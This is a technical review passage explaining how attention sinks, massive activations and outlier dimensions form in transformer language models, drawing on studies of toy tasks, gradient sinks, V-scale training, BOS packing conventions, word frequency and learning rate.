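These results fit the over-mixing account, but they don't distinguish it from the simpler idea that sinks absorb the attention of idle heads. That idea could explain the same results, because a longer text contains more tokens that are irrelevant to a given head, and a larger model may have more specialized heads that are idle most of the time. The two explanations also overlap, since a head that adds nothing to the output doesn't mix information between tokens.

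### A toy task with one busy head

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) introduces Bigram-Backcopy, a task small enough to analyse how training creates a sink. Each string in the task starts with a BOS token, followed by characters from a set of 64. After most characters, the next one is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character and come from the works of Shakespeare (the "bigram" part). The letters "t" and "e" and the space are triggers. After a trigger, the next character repeats the one before the trigger (the "backcopy" part), so "a" followed by "t" leads to another "a".

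The trained transformer has one attention head and one feed-forward block. The feed-forward block receives only the current character, which is enough for the bigram part. Backcopying requires the previous character, which only the attention head can provide.

The trained network split the two tasks in this way. When Guo and colleagues switched off the attention head, bigram predictions were unaffected but backcopying became worse than random guessing. When they switched off the feed-forward block, bigram predictions fell to near-random levels, while backcopying stayed much better than chance. The head was active on triggers, where it attended to the previous character, and dormant on all other characters, where it attended to the BOS token. They found similar behaviour in the Llama 2 7B head mentioned earlier, whose removal matters on GitHub text but not on Wikipedia text.

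The sink continued to grow after the network had learned the task. Both kinds of prediction were nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Attention to the BOS token began rising as the backcopying errors fell, then kept rising for thousands of steps while the BOS token's value vector kept shrinking.

### Why the sink keeps growing

To explain this, Guo and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which training changes only two things. One is $\alpha$, the attention score that ordinary characters give the BOS token. The other is $\beta$, the BOS token's value vector. All other attention scores on ordinary characters stay at zero. The network's scores for the 64 possible next characters are then

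$$\log p \;+\; \frac{e^{\alpha}\beta + c}{e^{\alpha} + M}$$

where $p$ holds the correct probabilities, $M$ is the number of ordinary characters so far, and $c$ is the sum of their value vectors. The first term, from the feed-forward block, is already the right answer. The fraction is the attention head's contribution, and it can only make the prediction worse or leave it alone. It is harmless if it adds the same amount to all 64 scores, because softmax ignores a shared shift.

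Suppose first that $\beta$ is the same in every entry and does no harm. The remaining clutter is $c/(e^\alpha + M)$, which shrinks roughly as $e^{-\alpha}$ once $\alpha$ is large. When clutter is small, the loss it causes is proportional to its square, $e^{-2\alpha}$. The gradient, meaning the rate at which the loss changes with $\alpha$, shrinks in the same proportion. Plain gradient descent therefore moves $\alpha$ at a speed of

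$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = k\,e^{-2\alpha}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \alpha(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log t$$

plus a bounded term, where $k$ is a constant and $t$ is training time. The score keeps rising but ever more slowly, gaining about 1.15 for every tenfold increase in training. In the 64-token example, ten times more training would raise the sink's score from 8 to 9.15 and its share of the attention from 98% to 99.3%, cutting the clutter by about two thirds.

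When $\alpha$ is fixed at a large value and $\beta$ can change, any unevenness in $\beta$ distorts the predictions, so training flattens $\beta$ until all its entries are nearly equal to their starting average. For a random starting vector with 64 entries, this reduces the norm to about one eighth of its initial value. The flattening gradient is proportional to the attention the BOS token receives. At 98% attention, it is about 60 times stronger than if all 64 tokens received equal attention.

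The two changes reinforce each other. A small, flat value vector makes attending to the BOS token harmless, which increases $\alpha$. More attention strengthens the gradient on the value vector, which makes the vector even smaller and flatter.

The theorem does not show that the sink must be strong. With a modest $\alpha$, the value vector could cancel the clutter exactly, and the loss would be just as low. That solution depends on the simplifying assumption that the character counts are the same in every context. In real sequences the counts vary, so a fixed value vector cannot cancel the clutter exactly in every context, whereas a high $\alpha$ always reduces it. This may be why the trained networks ended up with strong sinks.

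The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. The score grew logarithmically, as predicted, from about step 1,000 to 10,000, then grew faster before levelling off around step 100,000.

Guo and colleagues looked for the same pattern in OLMo 7B by running one short text, "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", through its checkpoints. In layer 24, the combined attention to the first token and the full stop rose quickly and then stayed above 90%. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the value vectors of both tokens shrank as the first token's attention score rose. They consider the match with logarithmic growth in OLMo inconclusive. These simultaneous changes are consistent with mutual reinforcement, but the evidence comes from only one layer and one text.

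The theorem does not cover large activations. One-layer and two-layer networks trained on the task developed sinks with small value vectors but no unusually large hidden states. Networks with three or more layers did develop large hidden states, and the BOS token's hidden state grew linearly under Adam. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, the sinks remained but the large hidden states did not appear. Mutual reinforcement can therefore produce a sink without a large activation, and something else must drive the activation up.

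### How a large activation helps a sink form

Removing a large activation from a trained model can remove its sinks. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted what the first feed-forward block of LLaMA3 8B adds to the BOS token, the sink rate stayed at zero in every layer. In a small network trained on Bigram-Backcopy, Guo and colleagues found that switching off the first layer similarly returned the middle layer's attention scores and value vectors to normal.

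Normalization explains how a large activation can help create a sink. When one coordinate dominates a token's vector, the normalized vector is nearly the same regardless of the token's content. Each head then computes nearly the same key for that token in every text. Gu and colleagues describe this key as a bias because queries can match it on any text. The first token is well suited to being a sink because it can attend only to itself, so nothing later in the text affects its vector.

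This benefit levels off quickly as the activation grows. In the invented token from the earlier table, the carrier is 300 and the other 999 coordinates are 1. Normalization turns the carrier into 31.4. If the carrier grows tenfold to 3,000, its normalized value only rises to 31.6. The heads receive almost the same dominant value, so a clearer key does little to explain why the activation would keep growing.

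Further growth does shrink the normalized values of the other coordinates, here from about 0.1 to 0.01. Two papers build explanations on this effect. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that sinks limit blending among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit blending between the sink token and the rest. It also reports that deleting the sink token's value vector can restore sinks in a model whose massive activations were entirely suppressed. This suggests that a sink needs a harmless value vector and that a massive activation is one way to provide it.

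*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) instead treats outliers as a way to control the scale of the rest of the vector. Clipping the outliers during training made models worse and sometimes caused training to diverge, which is evidence that the outliers are useful. But clipping changes both the forward computation and the gradients, so the result doesn't show which of the two made the outliers useful.

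### Why gradients pile up at the sink

In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao propose that massive activations grow because of what happens in the backward pass. After the network makes its predictions during training, this pass works backwards from the loss to compute a gradient for every internal value. The gradient measures how much a small change to that value would raise or lower the loss. Attention affects the size of these gradients as well as the predictions.

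For token $t$, a head outputs the attention-weighted sum of value vectors, $y_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj} v_j$. A small change $\delta$ to the value vector of token $s$ changes the output at token $t$ by $a_{ts}\delta$. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y_t$. The change at token $t$ then alters the loss by $a_{ts}\, g_t \cdot \delta$. Adding up the effects on token $s$ itself and every later token gives the gradient on the value vector:

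$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

The attention weights that carry value vectors forward to later tokens also carry gradients back, so a token that many others attend to receives a gradient from each of them. Chen, Lin and Yao call this accumulation a gradient sink.

Suppose 1,000 later tokens each give the first token 80% of their attention and another early token 2%, and each $g_t$ has length 1. If the $g_t$ all point the same way, the first token's value vector receives a gradient of length $1{,}000 \times 0.8 = 800$, and the other token's receives one of length 20. If the $g_t$ point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and the lengths are about $0.8\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 25$ and 0.6. In both cases, the first token's gradient is 40 times as large as the other's.

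Real gradients fall between these extremes, and even a weak shared direction matters. At the first token, the sum of the shared components grows with the number of later tokens, while the sum of the unrelated components grows only with the square root of that number. If each gradient has a shared component of length 0.1 and an unrelated component of length 1, the shared components add up to 80 at the first token, compared with about 25 for the unrelated ones.

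Gradients also reach the first token through its key, which affects how strongly later tokens attend to it. The key gradient depends on the difference between the first token's value vector and the head's output. When a head attends almost entirely to the first token, that difference is close to zero, which helps explain why the value gradient is larger than the key gradient. The gradient through the first token's query is exactly zero, because the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 100% whatever its query is.

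Chen, Lin and Yao measured the total gradient at the normalized input to each attention layer and compared the first token with the next 31. The median ratio across layers was typically between 10 and 100. This held for models they had trained and for four public ones: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. They computed the public models' gradients on the finished weights, so those ratios are not direct measurements of gradients during the original training. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, by a different group, reports supporting evidence from during training, when value gradients at the first token grew in the same middle and late layers as attention to it.

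### How a large RMS shrinks the gradient

The gradient next has to pass back through normalization to reach the residual stream. The version used in Llama-style models, RMSNorm, computes $y = \gamma \odot x/\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, where $x$ is the token's vector and $\gamma$ holds a learned scale for each coordinate. A small change to $x$ changes $y$ by roughly that amount divided by the RMS, so the gradient shrinks by the same factor on the way back:

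$$\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma_{\max}}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\,\|\nabla_y \mathcal{L}\|$$

Here $\gamma_{\max}$ is the largest learned scale in absolute value. Suppose it is 1, and gradients of length 40 and 1 arrive at the first token and an ordinary token, respectively. If both tokens have an RMS of 1, the gradients that pass through can be as long as 40 and 1. Raising the first token's RMS to 40 would lower its limit to 1, the same as the ordinary token's. In a model with 1,024 coordinates, a single carrier could produce that RMS by reaching $40 \times \sqrt{1{,}024} = 1{,}280$, which is well within the range of massive activations in real models.

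Measurements inside the models fit this explanation. Attention layers magnified the gradient far more at the first token than at other tokens. Normalization then shrank it most where the activation was largest. After both effects, the gradient on the residual stream usually kept about the same length as it passed back through the layer. Feed-forward blocks showed the same shrinking, but their magnification differed much less between the first token and the others, which suggests that attention is the main source of the gradient pile-up.

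The bound shows that a large activation would reduce the gradient, but it doesn't explain why training would produce large activations, since training minimizes the loss rather than the gradient. One possible reason is that gradient steps lengthen $x$. Scaling $x$ does not change the normalized vector, so the gradient that comes back through normalization is at right angles to $x$. A step in that direction makes $x$ slightly longer, and a larger gradient makes it grow faster, until the larger RMS weakens the gradient. This argument is only suggestive, because the optimizer updates the weights rather than the activation itself.

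### Testing the account with V-scale

If large gradients at the sink drive massive activations, weakening those gradients should produce smaller activations without removing the sinks. Chen, Lin and Yao tested this with a change called V-scale, which rescales each value vector before the head averages them:

$$\hat v = \frac{r}{r + C}\,v, \qquad r = \|v\|^2$$

The constant $C$ starts at the typical squared length of a value vector in a new model, and training then adjusts it for each head. A value vector ten times longer than typical passes through almost unchanged. One that is ten times shorter has $r = C/100$ and keeps only about 1% of its gradient in most directions, or 3% along the vector. Because sink tokens usually have short value vectors, V-scale weakens their gradients the most. V-scale does not change the formula for attention scores.

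The experiments compared pairs of models trained with and without V-scale at three sizes, using the same web text and settings within each pair. The models had about 0.1, 0.3 and 1 billion parameters and trained on 10, 21 and 26 billion tokens, respectively. In the 0.3-billion-parameter model, V-scale lowered the median gradient ratio at the first token from about 40 to 5.6. In the 0.3-billion and 1-billion models, the sinks stayed strong and grew stronger in several layers. The first token's hidden state became clearly smaller, and so did the feed-forward outputs that feed it, although V-scale does not act on those outputs directly.

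V-scale also shrinks short value vectors in the forward pass, which might by itself have removed the need for massive activations. Another 0.3-billion-parameter model, trained to test this possibility, kept value vectors at their original size in the forward pass but shrank their gradients as V-scale does. This backward-only control had a similar reduction in massive activations and kept substantial sinks, so changing the gradients was enough to suppress massive activations.

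In the 1-billion-parameter pair, V-scale had little effect on general performance. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 22.83 with V-scale and 22.84 without it. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, perplexity was slightly worse with V-scale, at 15.91 compared with 15.27. Average accuracy across ten tasks was 52.2% with V-scale and 51.6% without.

A compression test showed a much larger difference. The researchers stored weights and activations as 8-bit numbers, with one fixed scale for all the activations entering a layer, a method that a few very large values can easily disrupt. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose to 33.6 in the ordinary model but only to 25.5 with V-scale. On a test of finding one item among several similar ones in a 2,048-token text, the ordinary model's score fell from 65% to 3%, and the V-scale model's from 72% to 56%. Compressing only the part of the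 feed-forward blocks where V-scale had reduced activations most reproduced nearly all of this gap.

These results also help explain why Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues lost the sinks when they removed a large activation. They intervened on a finished model whose heads had developed alongside that activation. Deleting a feed-forward output also changes the direction of the token's vector as well as its size. The V-scale models trained with weaker gradients from the start and formed strong sinks with much smaller activations. Sinks in a finished model can therefore depend on a massive activation, even though a model trained differently can form them without one.

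The backward-only control shows that the value gradient matters, but it cannot distinguish between two reasons the massive activation might shrink. One is that weakening the gradient leaves less of it to dampen. The other comes from the forward-pass explanations, in which a massive activation helps keep the sink's value vector small and harmless. The network would learn to do this through the same gradient, so the control also weakens the training signal to make the value vector small.

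### An independent check, and a missing ceiling

McClendon and colleagues checked whether the gradient depends on the sink token's overall RMS or specifically on its largest carrier. They made separate copies of their 51-million-parameter model and removed one coordinate from each, either the largest carrier or one of the six next-largest coordinates, by zeroing the weights that write to it in every layer. Without further training, they ran one forward and backward pass on each copy and multiplied the gradient at the sink token by that token's RMS.

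If the gradient is proportional to 1/RMS, the product of the gradient and the RMS should stay constant. This product was 0.94 with the largest carrier removed and between 0.89 and 0.95 for the other coordinates. Removing the largest carrier therefore had no special effect on the gradient beyond changing the RMS.

The check is weak evidence for the exact 1/RMS relationship, because removing the largest carrier barely changes the RMS in this model. Even if the gradient had not changed, the product would have moved by 5%, which is less than the spread among the other coordinates. A stronger test would change the RMS several-fold while keeping the vector's direction the same.

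Even if the relationship is exact, it does not determine how large a massive activation should become. The bound gives an RMS large enough to keep the gradient below a chosen limit, but a smaller RMS might also be enough, and a larger one carries no penalty. In the earlier example, an RMS of 40 limits the gradient to 1 and an RMS of 80 limits it to 0.5, but nothing in the bound would stop growth at either value. As McClendon and colleagues point out, the gradient-sink account therefore predicts neither a peak nor a decline, yet the massive activation in their own model has both. Their experiments suggest that weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero, opposes the activation's growth.

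## How do the data and the training objective decide whether a sink forms, and where?

Changing only the text a transformer trains on can prevent an attention sink or move it to another token. Gu and colleagues showed this with the small LLaMA-style models described earlier. Their standard model has a sink rate of 18.18%, and each experiment changes one part of its training. They report one result per setting, and varying the batch size alone gave rates from 16.19% to 18.18%, so differences of a few points mean little.

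### Fewer distinct tokens, no sink

The standard run makes four passes over its 5-billion-token sample. Gu and colleagues kept the number of steps and the batch size fixed but cut the sample in stages to 50 million tokens, which required 400 passes. The sink disappeared as the sample shrank, and the sink rate stayed below 1% with 50 or 100 million tokens.

The models without sinks lacked variety in their training data. Too little training cannot explain the missing sinks, because every model in this comparison processed the same 20 billion tokens. In the batch-size experiment, a model that processed only a quarter as many tokens, all from the full sample, still reached 16.45%.

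Models that see the same text hundreds of times also overfit, memorizing it and getting worse at predicting new text. Gu and colleagues conclude that the amount of data matters and that overfitting does not. Their curves show that overfitting did not destroy an existing sink, because no sink ever formed. The curves are weaker evidence that overfitting did not stop a sink from forming, because the models with little data began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when the sink emerges in the standard run.

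### Moving the sink by changing a token or two

Developers usually join their training documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of equal length, a step called packing. The first token of a sequence is therefore whichever token follows the cut. Gu and colleagues replaced the tokens at chosen positions in every training sequence, either with a new random token each time or with the same token in all sequences. The table gives the resulting sink rates in percent, with a dash where they give no figure.

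| Change to the training sequences | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.18 | – | – |
| Random first token | 27.03 | – | – |
| Random second token | 20.99 | – | – |
| Random first and second tokens | 1.98 | 14.08 | – |
| Same token always first | 74.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Same token always second | 0.00 | 69.03 | 0.00 |
| Same token always third | 0.00 | 0.00 | 69.64 |

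A random first token raised the sink rate by half. This fits the idea that a sink needs no meaning, since later tokens don't need the content of a random token. But a token doesn't become a sink just because it is meaningless. A random second token didn't move the sink, and adding more random tokens tended to remove it.

The result with two random tokens is harder to explain. Xiao and colleagues attributed the first token's role to its visibility, and the first token is still the most visible one here. The second is visible to every token but the first, but this nearly equal visibility doesn't explain why the second is so clearly the stronger sink.

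Repeating the same token in every sequence had a far larger effect. Even when the repeated token was in third place, where the first two tokens cannot attend to it, the sink moved to it completely. One likely reason is that such a token starts with the same vector in every text, so the network can learn a suitable key and value for it directly. An ordinary first token could be any word, so the network has to detect that it comes first. A learned key that belongs to no token can also act as the sink.

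### How a network finds an unmarked first token

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced how Llama models distinguish the first token from later ones. In a model that reads left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, so each head returns that token's value vector unmixed. Every later token gets an average of several value vectors, which partly cancel out.

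They estimate the difference with a simple model. Suppose all value vectors have length 1 and share a common direction, and let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between each vector and that direction. If a token gives weight $p_i$ to token $i$, the expected squared length of the head's output $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

The first token has a single attention weight of 1, so the squared length of its attention output is also 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over 16 tokens, the squared weights sum to 1/16. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 as an example value, the squared length is about 0.30 and the length about 0.54. In Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, the first layer's attention output has an average length of 0.87 at the first token, 0.66 eight tokens later and 0.59 after 64. The feed-forward blocks in the first two layers then amplify this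 modest difference into a large vector that points the same way in every text.

Peng and colleagues also cite another group's intervention that supports this explanation. A token in the middle of a text became a sink when the group prevented it from attending to anything earlier, but not when they only enlarged its vector.

The same mechanism explains why the sink disappears when a text consists of one token repeated. The average of identical value vectors equals each of them, so attention gives every token the same output as the first. Gu and colleagues proved that all the repeated tokens have identical hidden states in models with rotary position encoding, which marks position only when comparing queries with keys. All of them therefore get massive activations, and attention spreads across them. On such texts the sink rate is zero in LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B.

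In GPT2-XL, the sink instead depends on the learned position vector that the model adds to each token's own vector. The sink rate remains 62% on repeated tokens. When Gu and colleagues swapped the position vectors of the first and fifth tokens, the rate fell to 1.4% at the first token and reached 58% at the fifth.

None of this explains the experiment with two random tokens. The first token attends only to itself whether or not it is random, so the cue was still present when the sink moved.

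### Changing what the model predicts

A language model never has to predict the first token of a sequence, which serves only as context. Gu and colleagues extended this exemption to the first few tokens by using prefix language modelling, which computes the loss only on the tokens after the prefix. With a prefix of five tokens, a sink still formed on a single token, but it could be any of the five, and the massive activation appeared on the same token.

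Prefix language modelling normally also lets the prefix tokens attend to one another in both directions. The first token then no longer stands out by attending only to itself, and every later token can attend to all five prefix tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the loss or the attention pattern allowed the sink to move.

What the model has to predict from the first position may also matter. If every sequence starts with a BOS token, the best next-token prediction there is always the overall distribution of opening tokens, whereas if the sequence starts with an ordinary word, the best prediction depends on that word. Peng and colleagues argue that training on this harder task keeps changing the first token's vector and slows the formation of a sink there.

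Attention sinks formed in models of about 1.4 billion parameters whether or not their training sequences started with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. After 20 billion tokens of training, the sink rate was 36% with BOS and 10% without it. After 100 billion, it was 77% with BOS and 80% without it. Starting with BOS may therefore make the sink form sooner. The two kinds of model scored about the same on standard tests.

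Their explanation makes a prediction that they could test by leaving the BOS position out of the loss. With nothing to predict there, the sink should form faster. They tried this at three learning rates, again with 20 billion tokens:

| Learning rate | Sink rate, ordinary loss | Sink rate, BOS position left out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 54.11% | 50.56% |
| 0.0004 | 67.97% | 54.92% |
| 0.0005 | 33.24% | 57.31% |

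The sink rate rose in one pair and fell in two, which is poor support for the explanation. The ordinary models also differ from each other by up to 35 points, so a single run at this stage of training is weak evidence about the effect of the loss. Average accuracy on six tests rose slightly in all three pairs, including the two in which the sink rate fell.

### Changing what each token can see

Some models limit attention to a window of recent tokens, so tokens far enough into the text cannot attend to the first token. Gu and colleagues found that tokens close enough to the start still attended to the first token of the text. Later tokens had no comparable sink, and they typically did not use the oldest token in their window as a substitute. This fits the explanation based on unmixed attention, because the oldest token in a later window has itself attended to earlier tokens and has nothing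 marking it as first.

The sink didn't form when the window was small enough. This may be partly due to how the sink rate is measured, which uses 64-token texts and a threshold of 0.3. If the window covers 19 tokens or fewer, at most 19 of the 64 tokens can attend to the first one, so the average attention it receives cannot exceed 0.297 and the sink rate must be zero. The result still agrees with Barbero and colleagues, who shortened the training texts and found that sinks almost vanished at a length of 128 tokens.

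Diffusion language models change both the training objective and which tokens can attend to each other. They learn to fill in masked tokens, and every token can attend in both directions. They generate text by unmasking it over many steps, and *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that their sinks often move during this process. In Dream-7B, a sink often starts at the rightmost masked token and shifts left as the model fills in the text, regardless of what the tokens are. In MMaDA-8B, sinks are rarer and mostly stay in place. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that sinks in diffusion language models often fall on mask tokens and white space.

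Diffusion language models also seem to depend less on particular sinks. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that masking the strongest sinks during generation only slightly reduces performance. Diffusion models differ from ordinary ones in their loss, attention pattern and way of generating text, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

### A packing convention that becomes a requirement

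Barbero and colleagues found that whether a finished model works without BOS can depend on whether every training sequence started with that token. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens each, packing the documents in different ways, and tested each model on text with and without BOS in front.

In two of the setups below, tokens could attend only to earlier tokens from their own document and to a BOS token fixed at the start of the sequence. The models in the first setup never trained with a separate BOS token, so the end-of-document marker was used in its place during the test.

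| Training setup | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without | Loss with BOS | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separate BOS | 65.10% | 65.15% | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| BOS always first in the sequence | 90.84% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| BOS before each document, attention within documents | 83.33% | 50.24% | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| BOS always first, attention within documents | 90.56% | 0.00% | 2.67 | 7.78 |

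A loss of 2.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 15, and 7.56 to about 1,900. Always putting BOS first during training did not lower the loss, yet the resulting models failed without it. When Barbero and colleagues removed the token from the other models, the loss rose by only 0.01, so the large loss comes from the training convention rather than from leaving out BOS in general.

As with Gemma 7B, some of the damage could come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost sink, because these models were never trained on inputs with an ordinary word in the first position.

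Mistral-7B can lose its sink without much harm. When Peng and colleagues removed BOS from version 0.3, the sink rate fell from 87% to 2%, but loss on 64-token texts improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. They attribute this to training with a sliding window, where BOS drops out of view in long texts and the model has to develop other ways of silencing a head.

Without BOS, Llama-3.1-8B's sink rate fell only from 94% to 89%, with nearly all the change in the first two layers, and its loss rose from 2.66 to 2.79. Peng and colleagues' explanation is that BOS was always visible when Llama models trained, which encouraged them to develop a sink tied to the first position. But BOS was also always visible during training in Barbero and colleagues' second and fourth setups, and those models lost their sinks completely without it.

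Llama looks more like the third setup, in which BOS precedes each document. In that setup, packing sometimes splits a document across two sequences, so the second sequence begins without BOS. A model may need to see some sequences like this to learn the positional cue. Varying the share of training sequences that begin with BOS would test this.

A model can also need the BOS token without needing every head that attends to it. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed the parts of several models that attended most to BOS but left the token in place. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy in Gemma-3-4B fell only from 64.8% to 64.1%. At 25%, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, though its perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6. Removing a head prevents it from adding the noise it would add if it lost only its sink, as in the 64-token example.

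### Do frequent words create outlier dimensions?

Outlier dimensions are large at many tokens, so a single position cannot explain them. One possible explanation is word frequency, which is extremely uneven in ordinary text. Puccetti and colleagues tested this on BERT-base, where removing coordinates 308 and 381 did so much damage. In each layer, they correlated the size of these two coordinates with how often the token at that position occurs in a corpus similar to BERT's training data. Both correlated with frequency much more strongly than random coordinates did. The overall pattern held when they excluded BERT's special tokens, which are extremely common.

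The two coordinates have different profiles across the layers:

- **Coordinate 381** tracks frequency most closely in the middle layers, and removing it does the most harm there, in layers 4 to 6.
- **Coordinate 308** tracks frequency in the early layers and much less in the final ones, but removing it hurts the prediction of masked words most near the end of the network.

RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, has a similar pair of coordinates. Coordinate 308 calls for caution because the layers where it tracks frequency are not the layers where the model depends on it most.

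A correlation like this doesn't show that frequency causes outliers, because frequent tokens differ from rare ones in other ways too. Many are punctuation or function words, and all get more training updates. Puccetti and colleagues therefore trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights on different versions of the text. The first version had a separator token after every sentence. The second had one only at the end of each 256-token sequence, which made separators about ten times rarer. The third kept the sentence separators but replaced many occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones.

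They then measured accuracy on MNLI, the sentence-pair test from the earlier BERT experiments, before and after removing each model's most damaging outlier dimension.

| Training text | Full model | Outlier removed | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator after each sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% | 12.7 |
| Far fewer separators | 79.2% | 47.4% | 31.8 |
| Common tokens often replaced | 76.8% | 74.4% | 2.4 |

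The third model's result supports a role for frequency, because flattening the distribution nearly removed the damage. The second model's result points the other way, because making a very common token rarer more than doubled the damage. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that the second model relied more heavily on its outlier because it had only one that mattered. They also note that random replacements made the third model worse overall, which may partly explain why its damage was smaller. The third model still developed two outlier dimensions, so the experiment is better evidence that the data affect how much a model uses its outliers than that the data decide whether outliers appear.

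Word frequency is probably not necessary for outlier dimensions to form, since they also appear in a model with no vocabulary. Puccetti and colleagues found two in a vision transformer, which processes image patches. Removing both lowered its accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%, while removing two random dimensions lowered it to 92.4%.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (cited earlier as *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*), looked for a link between outlier dimensions and token frequency in eight newer models that read left to right. They examined only the last layer and measured the frequency of the tokens a model predicts, whereas Puccetti and colleagues' correlations used the tokens it reads. In Pythia 12B, 36 of the 5,120 coordinates qualified as outliers. Zeroing them lowered next-token accuracy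 from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of distinct tokens predicted across 50,000 passages from 7,504 to 11,116. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

When Macocco and colleagues instead kept only those 36 coordinates, the model predicted just 195 distinct tokens and chose "the" about 15,000 times. The outliers push predictions towards common words by a nearly constant amount, which the other coordinates must outweigh when a rarer word fits better. Five of the eight models followed this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outliers barely changed accuracy.

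Removing BERT's outliers has the opposite effect, making the model predict common words more often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the type of model or from how each group identified outliers. Most of the last-layer outliers they studied aren't outliers in earlier layers, so the two groups may have studied different structures.

Pythia 12B also learned to favour common words before most of these outliers appeared. At step 500, it already over-predicted words such as "the" and "and" but had only one outlier dimension in its last layer. More appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000. The zeroing experiments show that the outliers in the finished model promote common words, but not that uneven word frequencies created them. To test that, researchers would have to train models on text with flatter word frequencies but intact grammar and meaning. Random replacement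 can't produce such text.

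## How do learning rate, weight decay and the optimizer govern their growth?

A higher learning rate usually produces more sink heads and larger outliers. Stronger weight decay also produces more sink heads, up to a point, but it makes massive activations smaller. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, affects whether large values gather in single coordinates.

Most of the models discussed so far trained with Adam or with AdamW, its usual version for language models. At each step, AdamW changes a weight $w$ as follows:

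$$w \;\leftarrow\; w - \eta\left(\frac{\hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat\nu}+\epsilon} + \lambda w\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. The optimizer keeps a running average of the weight's recent gradients, $\hat\mu$, and another of their squares, $\hat\nu$. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

The division cancels the overall size of the gradients, so a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about $\eta$ per step. Weight decay removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the weight at each step, so the learning rate scales both the decay and the gradient update.

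### Lower learning rates produce fewer sink heads

Gu and colleagues trained their small LLaMA-style models at four learning rates. After 20,000 steps, the sink rate was 32.23% with a learning rate of 0.0008, 18.18% with 0.0004, 11.21% with 0.0002 and 2.90% with 0.0001. A model with a lower learning rate also makes less progress in the same number of steps, so they ran another comparison that kept the learning rate times the number of steps constant.

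| Learning rate | Steps | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 10,000 | 23.44% | 3.79 |
| 0.0004 | 20,000 | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 16.81% | 3.68 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 6.29% | 3.67 |

Matching the runs shrank the gap between the highest and lowest sink rates from elevenfold to less than fourfold, but a clear difference remained. That difference comes mostly from the two ends of the table, since the middle two sink rates differ by less than the two points that batch size alone produced. The slowest run had the lowest loss and the fewest sink heads, so a low sink rate doesn't mean that a model has trained badly. The batch size results also suggest this, since raising it from 250,000 to 2 million tokens lowered the loss from 3.92 to 3.68 but hardly changed the sink rate.

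The matched runs also had the same total amount of weight decay, because AdamW's decay per step is proportional to the learning rate. But at a million tokens per step, the slowest run made 16 passes over the 5-billion-token sample and the fastest made two. Since a lack of variety in the data can prevent a sink, some of the difference could come from this repetition. Rerunning the comparison with fresh text at every step would settle this.

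Outlier dimensions respond to the learning rate in the same direction. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, measured them with kurtosis, which rises when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. They computed each coordinate's RMS across many tokens, $s_j$, and then

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} s_j^2\right)^2}$$

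The kurtosis is 1 when all coordinates are equal in size, and it approaches $d$, the number of coordinates, when one is much larger than the others. If 999 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 10, the kurtosis is about 9. If the large one has size 100, it is about 827.

In a 130-million-parameter model, lowering the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced the outliers without slowing training. In another model of similar size, raising it from 0.0004 to 0.001 increased the average kurtosis from 46.7 to 61.4. He and colleagues also split the change in kurtosis at each step into terms proportional to the learning rate $\eta$, to $\eta^2$ and to higher powers, and found that the terms in $\eta^2$ and above were the main source of growth.

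That result could help explain the matched runs. Halving the learning rate and doubling the steps leaves the total of the $\eta$ terms unchanged but halves the total of the $\eta^2$ terms, because $(\eta/2)^2 \times 2 = \eta^2/2$. The $\eta^2$ total would fall eightfold across the four runs. The connection is only suggestive, because He and colleagues measured outlier dimensions and Gu and colleagues counted sink heads.

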